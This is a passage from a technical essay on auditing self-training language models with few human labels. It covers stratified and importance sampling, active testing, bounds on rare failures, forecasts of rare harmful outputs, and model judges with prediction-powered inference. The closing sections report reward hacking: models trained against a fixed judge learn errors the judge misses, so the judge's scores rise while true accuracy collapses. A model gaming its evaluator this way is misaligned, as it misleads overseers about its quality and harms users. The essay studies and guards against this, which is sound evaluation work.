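| Neyman allocation | 183 | 67 | 1.09 points | 35% lower |
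| Half and half | 125 | 125 | 1.20 points | 21% lower |
| Mostly hard inputs | 50 | 200 | 1.81 points | 79% higher |

Neyman allocation cuts the variance by about a third, so 250 labels give as precise an estimate as roughly 390 random ones. The allocation in the last row goes too far, leaving only 50 labels for 90% of the inputs, which is too few to measure them.

Neyman's formula requires error rates that the developer doesn't know yet. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) consider the formula generally infeasible for monitoring because estimating those rates would take many labels. A self-training loop is an easier case because earlier audits provide rough estimates, and the half-and-half row suggests that these are good enough. *TS-Neyman* (2026) proposes a method that updates the allocation as labels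 arrive.

### A decline confined to the hard inputs

Suppose a round of training raises the error rate on hard inputs from 30% to 45% and doesn't change the rate on easy ones. The overall error rate rises only from 4.8% to 6.3%. With known baselines, a false alarm rate of 5% and power of 80%, the developer needs about 1,375 random labels to detect the rise, by the formula for a single audit. If the developer draws and tests only hard inputs, about 60 labels are enough.

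Part of this saving comes from testing the hard inputs separately. That test needs 61 hard inputs, and a random sample of about 610 inputs already contains them, so the developer can stop there. The rest comes from not labelling the other 550, which is possible only if the developer can tell which inputs are hard before anyone marks the outputs.

Neyman allocation helps less here because it is meant for estimating overall accuracy. An audit that used it and tested only the overall error rate would still need about 825 labels to catch this decline.

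### A random core with targeted strata

The model could just as well get worse on easy inputs. If its error rate on them rises from 2% to 5%, the overall rate rises from 4.8% to 7.5%, which affects more users than the decline on hard inputs did. About 450 labels on randomly chosen inputs would reveal this decline, but no number of labels on hard inputs would.

A developer who wants protection against both can combine a random core with extra labels for the hard stratum:

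1. Draw 250 inputs at random from all current inputs. About 225 will be easy and 25 hard.
2. Draw another 60 from the hard inputs only, which brings the hard total to 85.
3. Test each stratum separately with a false alarm rate of at most 2.5%. The developer raises an alarm at 10 errors among the easy inputs or 35 among the hard ones.
4. Reweight the two error rates to estimate overall accuracy.

This design catches the decline on hard inputs about 79% of the time, compared with about 31% for a single test on 310 random inputs. For the decline on easy inputs, the rates are about 69% and 64%.

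Step 3 divides the usual 5% false-alarm rate between the two strata, because false alarms add up across strata as they do across rounds. Without this correction, five strata would give at least one false alarm in about 23% of audits. The correction adds few labels, raising the number of hard labels needed from about 60 with one test to 77 with two strata, 98 with five and 114 with ten. The extra strata themselves add more, because each needs its own labels.

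The same correction applies to charts that add up evidence across rounds. A developer who keeps one CUSUM chart for each of two strata can guarantee an average of 100 rounds before a false alarm by raising the threshold from ln 100 = 4.6 to ln 200 = 5.3.

The random core also protects against a bad choice of strata. If the model gets worse on a kind of input that has no stratum of its own, the core still includes those inputs in their natural proportion. When the affected group is very small, neither part of the design will contain many examples of it. The section "What can a small audit say about rare failures?" covers that case.

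### Importance sampling and active testing

Importance sampling extends this idea by giving each input its own chance of selection. The developer keeps the estimate unbiased by weighting each verdict in inverse proportion to that chance. An error on an input that was twice as likely to be selected as in a uniform random sample therefore counts as half an error.

Aiming labels at inputs the model is likely to get wrong can, in theory, greatly reduce the number needed. If the developer knew which outputs were wrong and drew only from those, a single label would give the exact error rate. In practice, the developer has to guess, and a bad guess can distort the estimate. Suppose the developer gives an input a twentieth of the usual chance of being drawn because it looks easy, but it is drawn and its output turns out to be wrong. That error counts as 20, which adds eight percentage points to the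 estimated error rate in a sample of 250. A common safeguard is to draw some inputs uniformly at random. If a tenth of the draws are uniform, no error can count as more than ten.

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, turned this into a procedure that chooses one input at a time:

1. A second model, called the surrogate, estimates how badly the tested model is likely to do on each unlabelled input.
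2. The developer draws the next input at random, with a higher probability for inputs where the expected loss is larger.
3. Someone labels it, and a weight corrects for its chance of selection.
4. The developer can retrain the surrogate on the new label before the next draw.

In tests on image classifiers, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling to reach the same precision on the simpler datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of images, it needed about half as many.

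These savings have been harder to reproduce with language models. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* that a surrogate smaller than the tested model and never retrained could choose the inputs well. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted that approach to models that write out their answers in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, but it did no better than random sampling on any of four benchmarks. The surrogate was often confident where the tested model was not, and the weights magnified these mismatches. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) found that random sampling also beat the original form of active testing on two image datasets, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly.

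In a stratified method by Liu, Liu and colleagues, a smaller model answers each question ten times, and the developer sorts the questions into five strata by how much those answers differ in meaning. The developer then assigns more labels to the strata where the small model is less consistent. To reach the same precision as random sampling, the method needed 144 labels instead of 200 on a general knowledge test and 22 instead of 30 on graduate-level science questions. The average saving over four benchmarks was 22.9%. To keep the allocation cautious, a constant in the formula ensures that no input is more than about 1.7 times as likely to be selected as any other, apart from rounding.

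### Combining strata with importance sampling

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro combine stratified sampling with importance sampling. The developer divides the inputs into strata, gives each stratum its proportional share of labels, and uses importance sampling within each one. Importance sampling finds more errors when the guesses about individual inputs are good, and the strata limit the damage when they are bad.

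They tested this on six classification tasks. The table gives relative efficiency, which is the variance under random sampling divided by the variance under each method. A value of 2 means that the method needs half as many labels as random sampling to reach the same variance.

| Task | Error rate | Labels | Strata alone | Importance sampling alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.0% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
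| Breast cancer diagnosis | 2.5% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Everyday images (CIFAR-10) | 18.8% | 200 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.66 |
| Credit default | 18.9% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Private company data | 0.4% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Private company data | 0.4% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

The largest gains came where errors were rare and the scores used to select inputs were informative. On MNIST, 100 selected labels gave an estimate as precise as about 900 random ones. On the breast cancer data, importance sampling alone was slightly worse than random sampling, but combining it with strata was better than random sampling. With 80 labels on a smaller set of digits, however, the combination was less efficient than importance sampling alone (2.20 versus 3.44).

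Methods that adjust their choices as labels arrive did even better on MNIST, with an efficiency of up to 12.82, but not in the breast cancer row of the table. All these results come from fixed classifiers and selected settings in a larger grid. A developer has to choose the strata and scores before seeing the labels, so the gains in a real audit could be smaller.

### Searching for a local decline

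The developer may not know where a decline will occur. Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar (2025), in *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity*, propose PASS, a method that searches for it over many rounds. In each round, PASS assigns some labels to inputs close to those where the model recently made large errors, and the rest to regions of the input space that nobody has checked for a long time. An EWMA chart then tracks the size or spread of the errors and raises an alarm if it grows too much.

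The researchers tested PASS on models of four mathematical functions with two to eight input variables, then shifted the correct outputs in a region covering 1% of the input space. Each method had 20 labels per step and averaged 200 steps before a false alarm. With the labels split equally between its two parts, PASS detected sudden shifts with a 38.62% shorter delay on average than random sampling. Spending 80% of the labels on unvisited regions usually slowed detection, and the researchers recommend spending 20 to 50% there.

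This is harder to apply to a language model for two reasons. PASS can request a label at any point in the input space, whereas a developer would have to find real questions similar to the ones that failed. The tested models also predicted numbers, so an unusually large error was a sign of change. With right-or-wrong verdicts, searching near past errors would mostly turn up questions that were always hard, so a developer should look for strata with more errors than they had at an earlier checkpoint. Labels collected near past errors also overrepresent failures. They can support an alarm, but they must be reweighted before they are used to estimate overall accuracy.

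### Deciding which inputs are hard

**The model's own confidence** is the easiest guide to obtain for which inputs to label, but it is the worst one for a self-training loop, because training on majority votes can turn a common mistake into a unanimous one. An audit that treated agreement as a sign of an easy question would then give the fewest labels to the errors the loop had reinforced most.

Even without a self-training loop, a model's confidence can be a poor guide to which inputs to label. In one of Kossen and colleagues' experiments, selecting inputs by an image classifier's own uncertainty worked worse than selecting them at random, because the classifier was confident about some of its largest errors. The best surrogate in that experiment was a random forest, a different kind of model that needs less compute. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a surrogate can help by making different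 mistakes from the model being tested, even if it isn't more accurate.

A model's confidence is more useful for finding errors than for estimating how common they are. *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) compared seven sampling methods on DistilBERT, a small language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. With 200 labels, random sampling found 17 to 22 errors, while a method that favoured low-confidence inputs found 75 to 85. But random sampling was consistently among the better methods for estimating accuracy. Favouring uncertain inputs therefore helps a developer who wants mistakes to study, but it doesn't make an audit's estimate of accuracy more precise.

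Strata based on current confidence also change from round to round, which can create a false decline. Suppose the model gets 30 of 100 hard inputs wrong and 18 of 900 easy ones. Training then makes it more confident on 50 of the hard inputs, including 10 it gets wrong, so those 50 now count as easy. The error rate rises from 30% to 40% among hard inputs and from 2% to 2.9% among easy ones, even though the model's answers haven't changed. The developer should fix the rule for assigning strata before the loop starts and apply it to every checkpoint.

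**Categories assigned by people**, such as subject, language or length of problem, don't depend on the model, so training can't change them. The developer can also use them to see what went wrong after an alarm. They improve the overall estimate only if error rates differ between categories. In Marsigli and Lopez de Haro's experiments, grouping images by predicted digit was no better than random sampling, but grouping the private data by predicted class and model version made each label as useful as about two and a half random ones. Categories can also miss damage that is spread across them, such as errors on every question with a particular kind of misleading wording.

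**Disagreement between checkpoints** is the best guide to which inputs to label when the developer only wants to know whether accuracy has changed and each question has a single correct answer. Neyman allocation then gives no labels to inputs on which the checkpoints agree, which is the same as the earlier method of labelling only disagreements. The developer still needs a random core of labelled inputs to measure how accurate the model is.

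A developer can sort inputs by an outside model's scores, without relying on the model under test. The outside model should stay the same throughout the loop and have no role in selecting training data. Its mistakes can make the estimate less precise, but they don't bias it as long as every stratum gets some labels and the developer reweights the results. Sorting inputs is therefore a safer use of an outside model than grading them.

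The effect on precision depends on how the labels are allocated. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted outputs into ten strata by automatic score and gave each stratum its proportional share of labels. On three sets of human preference judgments, this reduced the mean squared error by 7 to 38% compared with sampling that ignored the scores. They then used the scores to predict where human verdicts would vary most and gave those strata more labels, following Neyman's formula. Across 19 question-answering systems, with 250 labels each, the change in error relative to proportional allocation ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

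The worst result came from overconfident scores. In one system's highest-scoring stratum, the scores were almost 1, but people accepted only 77% of the answers. Because the scores implied almost no errors, the formula cut the stratum's labels from 25 to 5. When the researchers made the scores more extreme, the error increased in 26 of 27 tests. Proportional allocation is therefore safer when the scores are untested. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes GLIDE, a software library that offers both proportional allocation and a version of Neyman allocation based on a model's labels.

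A small audit also needs to use few strata. Liu, Zou and colleagues tested one design that divided 100 labels among 40 strata, 30 of which received only two labels each. Halving the number of score groups made the estimate more precise. In the method with the smaller surrogate model, five strata did better on average than two, three or eight.

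## What can a small audit say about rare failures?

Oversampling hard inputs works when the developer can tell where failures are likely, but some failures occur on inputs that look like any others. For example, a model might reveal private data in one output out of 1,000. A small audit will probably contain no such output, and the developer then has to decide what the clean result means.

### The rule of three

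Suppose people label *n* randomly chosen outputs and find no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, all *n* outputs are clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

upper bound ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand described in a 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

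| Labels, all clean | 95% upper bound | Failures per million outputs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

A single failure in the sample raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. If labellers miss half of all failures, roughly as people did with faulty programs in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the bound for a sample in which they find none doubles to 6/*n*.

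### A failure that occurs once in 1,000 outputs

An audit of 100 labels has a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of containing at least one failure of a type that occurs once in 1,000 outputs. If the rate doubles, the chance rises only to 18%, so most audits would contain none in either case.

Detecting the doubling takes about 8,000 labels according to the formula for a known baseline, with the usual 5% false alarm rate and 80% power. A sample of that size contains 8 failures on average at the old rate and 16 at the new one. An exact test needs about 9,000 labels because the failure count can only be a whole number.

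Labellers can also obscure rare failures by rejecting good outputs. If labellers wrongly reject 1% of good outputs, 8,000 labels will include about 80 false failures, which would hide a rise in real failures from 8 to 16. Experts would have to recheck every rejected output to identify the real failures.

### Why twenty clean rounds don't certify the latest checkpoint

Each round of self-training produces a different model, so a developer who labels 100 outputs per round can't treat twenty clean rounds as 2,000 clean labels from one model, which would give a bound of 0.15%. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes the same point about road tests of self-driving vehicles, which support a reliability claim only if the software stays the same throughout.

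The bound of 0.15% holds for the average failure rate of the twenty checkpoints. But if the first 19 never failed, the latest could fail on 3% of inputs without pushing the average above 0.15%. The latest checkpoint's own 100 labels give a bound of 3%, and the other 1,900 don't lower that bound unless the developer assumes something about how fast the model changes.

If the failure rate can rise by at most 0.01 percentage points per round, the age penalty described earlier gives a bound of about 0.25% for the latest checkpoint. If it can rise by at most 0.1 points per round, the bound is 1.1%. As before, the labels alone can't show which limit is right.

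### The limits of testing in software reliability

Engineers who certify safety-critical software met this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the requirement that critical aircraft systems fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Suppose a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failure and the assessor knows nothing else about it. In their model, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours without failure is

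*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

The program therefore has only an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. To have an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, it must first complete a billion failure-free hours of testing. If we count outputs instead of hours, a model with no failures in 100 labeled outputs has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing another million without a failure.

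In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated that if a system fails on one ten-hour mission in a billion, testing one copy would take 1.1 million years on average to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

Littlewood and Strigini also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from a program's improvement as programmers fix its bugs. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Even if that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the required level, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. They add that a fix can introduce a new fault of any size, so a clean record from before the fix isn't automatically evidence that the fixed program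 is reliable. This objection also applies to checkpoints, because a round of training can change a model's behaviour on any input.

Faster computers have since made much longer tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that the main doubt may then be whether the test software judges the results correctly. They also say that no single numerical limit applies to all systems, because the strongest supportable claim depends on the system and the evidence. In a human audit, the model can already produce outputs easily, and the number of labels limits the size of the test.

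### When prior evidence helps

Evidence from outside the test can reduce the testing needed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates the savings for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe as a human driver takes 275 million miles without a fatality.

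An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver needs 69 million miles, while one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million. The method, conservative Bayesian inference, uses only the belief the assessor can justify and assumes the worst about everything else.

The same calculation works for an audit. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 outputs, a developer using the rule of three needs 3,000 labeled outputs with no failures. A developer who is already 90% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 needs about 750, and one who is only 10% confident needs about 5,200.

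That confidence itself needs strong evidence. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a development method has succeeded in all *n* earlier projects and the assessor knows nothing else, the expected chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes in eight projects would therefore give 90%. In the audit example, a success is a model that fails on fewer than 1 in 100,000 outputs, and confirming one success by random testing would take about 300,000 labels with no failures among them. The earlier projects must also closely resemble the new one, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure similarity between software projects.

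Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety component that engineers can verify separately, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop, is a more practical source of confidence. For a language model, the nearest equivalent may be a filter that training doesn't change. It would support claims only about the kinds of failure it can block.

An earlier version's record can also count as prior evidence. If the assessor is certain that an updated car is no worse than the old one, the old car's 69 million clean miles count in full. If the assessor is 99% confident, the updated car needs another 19 million miles. At 80% confidence, it needs 170 million, more than the original car did, because the strong prior belief was about the old version. In a self-training loop, the audit is meant to find out whether the new checkpoint is worse, so assuming 99% confidence that it isn't would presuppose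 the answer.

Assumptions that are conservative for one calculation may not be conservative for another. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show that the worst-case assumptions for a bound on the failure rate differ from those for the chance of no failures in the next *m* uses. The tests must also be independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that if the assessor doubts this, more failure-free results can eventually reduce confidence in a bound, unless the assessor thinks the software might be completely free of faults, which few people would believe of a language model.

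### Searching for failures

A developer can have people or another model write prompts designed to provoke a rare failure, rather than wait for it to turn up. A single failure disproves the claim that the model never fails in that way. But the number of failures found doesn't show how often users will encounter them, because the prompts aren't a random sample of those users send.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that automated searches can find failures too rare to matter in practice and can miss others by searching in the wrong place. A search that finds no failures therefore gives no upper bound on the failure rate.

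Importance sampling, the reweighting method from the previous section, can estimate how often a rare failure occurs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied it to answers from models they had altered to respond harmfully more often. With 500 samples, they could estimate a harmful-response rate of about 1 in 10,000.

They also showed that checking only one answer per prompt can miss many failures. When Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, gave its most probable answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

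But each of these estimates applies to one prompt, and harmless rewording could change the rate by several orders of magnitude. The method also requires access to the model's weights and an AI judge that reliably recognises harm.

### Extrapolating from near-failures

Jones and colleagues forecast rare failures from prompts that come close to causing them. Even if a model answers a prompt safely, it may have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering it harmfully. They call this chance the elicitation probability, and use it as follows:

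1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of every prompt in an evaluation set.
2. Convert each one to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which is higher for more dangerous prompts.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts above it.
4. Extend the line to estimate the score that one prompt in a much larger deployment will reach.

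For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight line continues, the exponent shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in prompts, to 2.67 at 10,000 prompts and 1.78 at 100,000. The worst prompt in 100,000 should therefore cause a failure with a probability of 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1.7%.

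They tested this mainly on requests to Claude models for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 100 with 100 prompts and about 20 with 1,000.

The method assumes that the evaluation prompts come from the same distribution as deployment prompts, and that the line stays straight beyond the data. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested on real user prompts marked as toxic. They also proved that the forecast can be badly wrong if deployment includes a rare, dangerous kind of prompt that the evaluation set lacks. In one experiment, fine-tuning models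 to make the forecast more accurate reduced its squared error by a factor of about 60, but they warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of safety.

A developer has little chance of catching such errors in advance. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes extrapolations of this kind as extremely difficult to evaluate in practice.

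Ordinary audit labels are also not enough for the method, because a prompt's elicitation probability can't be estimated from one right-or-wrong verdict. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of a particular harmful answer directly from the model. In a smaller experiment, they sampled at least 100 answers per prompt and used a program to search them for keywords. With 1,000 prompts, that is at least 100,000 answers, too many for people to label. The developer would also have to repeat the forecast for each new checkpoint.

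### What to report after a clean audit

After 300 clean labels, a developer could write:

> People labelled 300 outputs from checkpoint 20 on inputs drawn at random from the first week of November and found no failures. If the labellers recognised every failure, the failure rate on such inputs is below 1%, with 95% confidence.

The confidence level describes the audit procedure. If the true failure rate were 1% or more, at most about 5% of such audits would find no failures. The probability that this checkpoint's failure rate is below 1% also depends on prior evidence.

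The developer should define what counts as a failure before anyone sees the outputs, because reclassifying a single borderline case as harmless would lower the bound from 1.6% to 1%. If the audit covers several kinds of failure, it should also give a bound for all of them together. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining separate bounds compounds their pessimism. If 300 outputs contain none of ten kinds of failure, adding ten bounds of 1% gives 10%, but the same labels give a bound of 1% for all ten together.

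Results from a targeted search belong in a separate statement that describes how people searched and for how long. A forecast also needs a separate statement that lists its assumptions. Neither justifies lowering the bound from the random sample.

A clean audit also doesn't show that the model hasn't declined. If the failure rate had risen tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, an audit of 300 labels would still contain no failures 74% of the time.

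## Can a model judge reduce the number of human labels needed?

A model judge is an AI model that marks another model's outputs as right or wrong. It can grade thousands of outputs cheaply, but it makes mistakes. A developer can have the judge grade many outputs and have people grade a few of the same kind, then use the human labels to correct the judge's average error. In the 250-label example, a good judge cuts the human labels needed by a quarter to a half. If the self-training loop also uses that judge to filter its training data, the saving can almost disappear.

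### Prediction-powered inference

The method comes from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023). In an audit it works like this:

1. The developer draws 5,000 current outputs at random, and the judge grades them all. It accepts 89%.
2. People label another 200 outputs from the same source, without seeing the judge's verdicts. They accept 86%.
3. The judge also grades those 200 outputs and accepts 90%, so on average it is four points too lenient.
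4. The developer subtracts the four points from 89% and gets an estimate of 85%.

As a formula:

estimate = judge's average on the large set + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the labelled set

The human labels alone would have given 86%. The judge accepted a slightly larger share of the 200 labelled outputs than of the large set, which suggests that the labelled ones were a little easier than usual. The method corrects for this chance difference, so it needs fewer human labels.

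The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, because the judge's systematic error appears in both terms and cancels. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the resulting confidence intervals are valid without any assumption about the judge. Both sets must come from the same checkpoint and the same mix of inputs. Any mistakes the labellers make carry over into the correction.

A poor judge can still add noise. *PPI++* (2023) therefore gives the judge a weight *w*:

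estimate = human average + *w* × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the labelled set)

A weight of 1 gives the first formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. With the best weight and an unlimited supply of judged outputs,

variance = variance with human labels alone × (1 − *r*²)

Here *r* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. It is 1 if they always match and 0 if they are unrelated.

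### How many labels a judge saves

Chen, Guo and Li (2026) show in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* that the number of labels needed shrinks by the same factor. The audit that needed 252 labels to catch a fall from 90% to 85% needs about 190 if *r* is 0.5 and about 130 if *r* is 0.7.

The developer can calculate *r* from the judge's error rates:

*r* = *J* × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / (*q*(1 − *q*)) )

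*J* is the judge's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, *p* is the share of outputs that people accept, and *q* is the share that the judge accepts. For a model with 85% accuracy, a judge that accepts 95% of correct outputs and rejects half of the wrong ones has an *r* of 0.5. Rejecting three-quarters of the wrong ones would raise *r* to about 0.7.

These savings are a best case, for several reasons:

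- **The set of judged outputs is finite.** With 1,300 judged outputs and an *r* of 0.7, the audit needs about 140 human labels instead of 130. Chen, Guo and Li found that the gains level off at 10 to 20 judged outputs per label. In one of their examples, which classified cells, *r*² was 0.97, but the labels needed fell only from 785 to 325 because just 500 further cells had predictions.
- **Small samples give a poor estimate of the weight.** *No Free Lunch* (2025) proves, for normally distributed data, that a developer who estimates the weight from the same labels needs a minimum number of them before the judge helps at all. If *r* is zero, the result is always worse than with human labels alone. Chen, Guo and Li's formula is least reliable below about 25 labels.
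- **Judges hardly help with rare failures.** If the model fails once in 1,000 outputs, the judge with an *r* of 0.5 in the example above has an *r* of only 0.06, and it saves less than 1% of the labels. Chen, Guo and Li found the same with skin images, of which 1.8% showed melanoma. Their best classifier reduced the labels needed from 1,334 to 1,296.

In a paired comparison, *r* is the correlation between the changes in the two sets of verdicts. If the same judge gives identical answers identical verdicts and makes independent errors on different ones, it reduces the paired audit from about 220 items to about 155. If people label only the disagreements, the number of labels falls from 27 to 19, which is too few to rely on the formula.

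### The factor-of-two limit

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that no other unbiased method can save more than this when each verdict is either right or wrong and people label a random sample. They also proved that *r*² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than the model is right, so such a judge can at best halve the number of human labels.

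Suppose the model is right on 90 of 100 outputs and the judge agrees with people on 90. The most useful judge with that agreement rate rejects all 10 wrong outputs and 10 correct ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. Its *r*² is 0.44, so the audit needs about 140 labels instead of 252.

A judge that usually agrees with people may not reduce the number of human labels needed. For example, a judge that accepts every output of this model agrees with people 90% of the time, but its verdicts don't help identify which outputs are wrong. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge can have any agreement rate from 50% to just under 100% and still save no labels.

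In one set of experiments, even judges stronger than the tested model rarely saved more than half the human labels. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, right-or-wrong verdicts saved that many only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat.

The factor-of-two limit doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when the judge has special training for the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to a factor of four. But when the model grades itself, or a similar model grades it, a developer shouldn't expect to save more than half of the human labels.

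### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a judge to the running-risk monitoring described earlier, which tracks a model's average error rate since monitoring began. At each step, people label a few outputs, and the judge grades those and a larger set. The developer estimates the current error rate by prediction-powered inference, with a weight calculated only from earlier steps. A confidence bound on the average of these estimates triggers the alarm as before. The limit on false alarms holds no matter how inaccurate the judge is.

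Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, with questions from several benchmarks. Each step had one labelled question and 15 unlabelled ones. They introduced harder questions from step 200 on, and the running error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 530 with labels alone, at about step 500 with a judge added, and at about step 450 with the strongest judge, GPT-4.1. Measured from step 280, the delay fell from about 250 steps to about 220 or 170, a reduction of 12% or 32%.

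The saving is modest partly because the correction can push a single estimate below 0 or above 1, and the confidence bound must cover this wider range. In a test on images, an inaccurate judge with a fixed weight could even delay the alarm. An adaptive weight prevented most of this delay.

The default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so alarms would come later under a 5% limit. The monitored model also stayed the same while the questions changed. In a self-training loop, the model itself changes, and the judge's verdicts may influence how it changes.

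### When the judge also filters the training data

Suppose a loop trains only on outputs that the judge accepts. Wrong outputs that the judge fails to detect then enter the training data as if they were correct. The next checkpoint therefore tends to make more of the kinds of errors the judge misses, and *r* falls.

A high *r* before training does not prevent reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy for quality by its correlation with true quality on a starting model's outputs. It defines reward hacking as training on that proxy that leaves true quality lower than it was at the start.

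Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured the decay by training small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems. The reward came from a fixed judge that was given the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The table shows the change over 150 steps for a model with half a billion parameters.

| Size of judge | True accuracy | Answers the judge accepts | Wrong answers the judge accepts |
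|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 33% to 9% | 68% to 100% | 45% to 99% |
| 3 billion parameters | 33% to 25% | 57% to 91% | 27% to 86% |
| 7 billion parameters | 33% to 33% | 47% to 58% | 16% to 47% |

The last column comes from training problems and the others from 200 held-out ones, so together they give only a rough value for *r*. For the smallest judge, *r* falls from about 0.33 to 0.03 or less, even assuming the judge accepts every correct answer by the end. For the largest, it falls from about 0.62 to at most 0.52. A comparison model trained on the correct answers ended at 32% accuracy, which suggests that the weaker judges caused the losses.

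A judge can also become less useful because the model it grades improves. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, gave one judge, GPT-4o mini, answers from models of different sizes. Larger models made subtler mistakes, and the judge accepted 55% of the wrong answers from a model with 14 billion parameters, compared with 12% from one with half a billion.

### Why the judge's scores alone are not an audit

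Suppose accuracy in the running example falls from 90% to 85% while the model learns in training to make errors that the judge misses. The judge still accepts 95% of correct outputs.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| Wrong outputs the judge accepts | 50% | 90% |
| All outputs the judge accepts | 90.5% | 94.3% |
| Average correction from human labels | −0.5 points | −9.3 points |
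| Correlation *r* | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Best-case saving in labels | 21% | less than 1% |

The judge's scores alone show an improvement of almost four points, but new human labels show that these scores are now 9.3 points too high. Subtracting this error gives the true 85%. The estimate stays unbiased because the correction grows with the judge's error. However, the judge no longer reduces the number of human labels needed, because it now accepts nearly everything and we can't use its verdicts to tell whether the labelled outputs were easier or harder than usual.

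This works only if the correction comes from the current checkpoint. With last round's correction of half a point, the estimate would be almost 94%.

Rajput and colleagues saw a similar gap in a real loop that trained a model on a stronger model's corrections of answers the judge rejected. The judge's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3%, while the true error rate of the answers delivered to users ranged from 14% to 32%. This was a single training run that didn't train on accepted answers. In a simulation with a simple classifier, also training on accepted answers raised the final error rate from 25% to 30%, while the judge's estimate was about 4.5% in both cases. They conclude that developers need a small, regular sample with independently verified labels.

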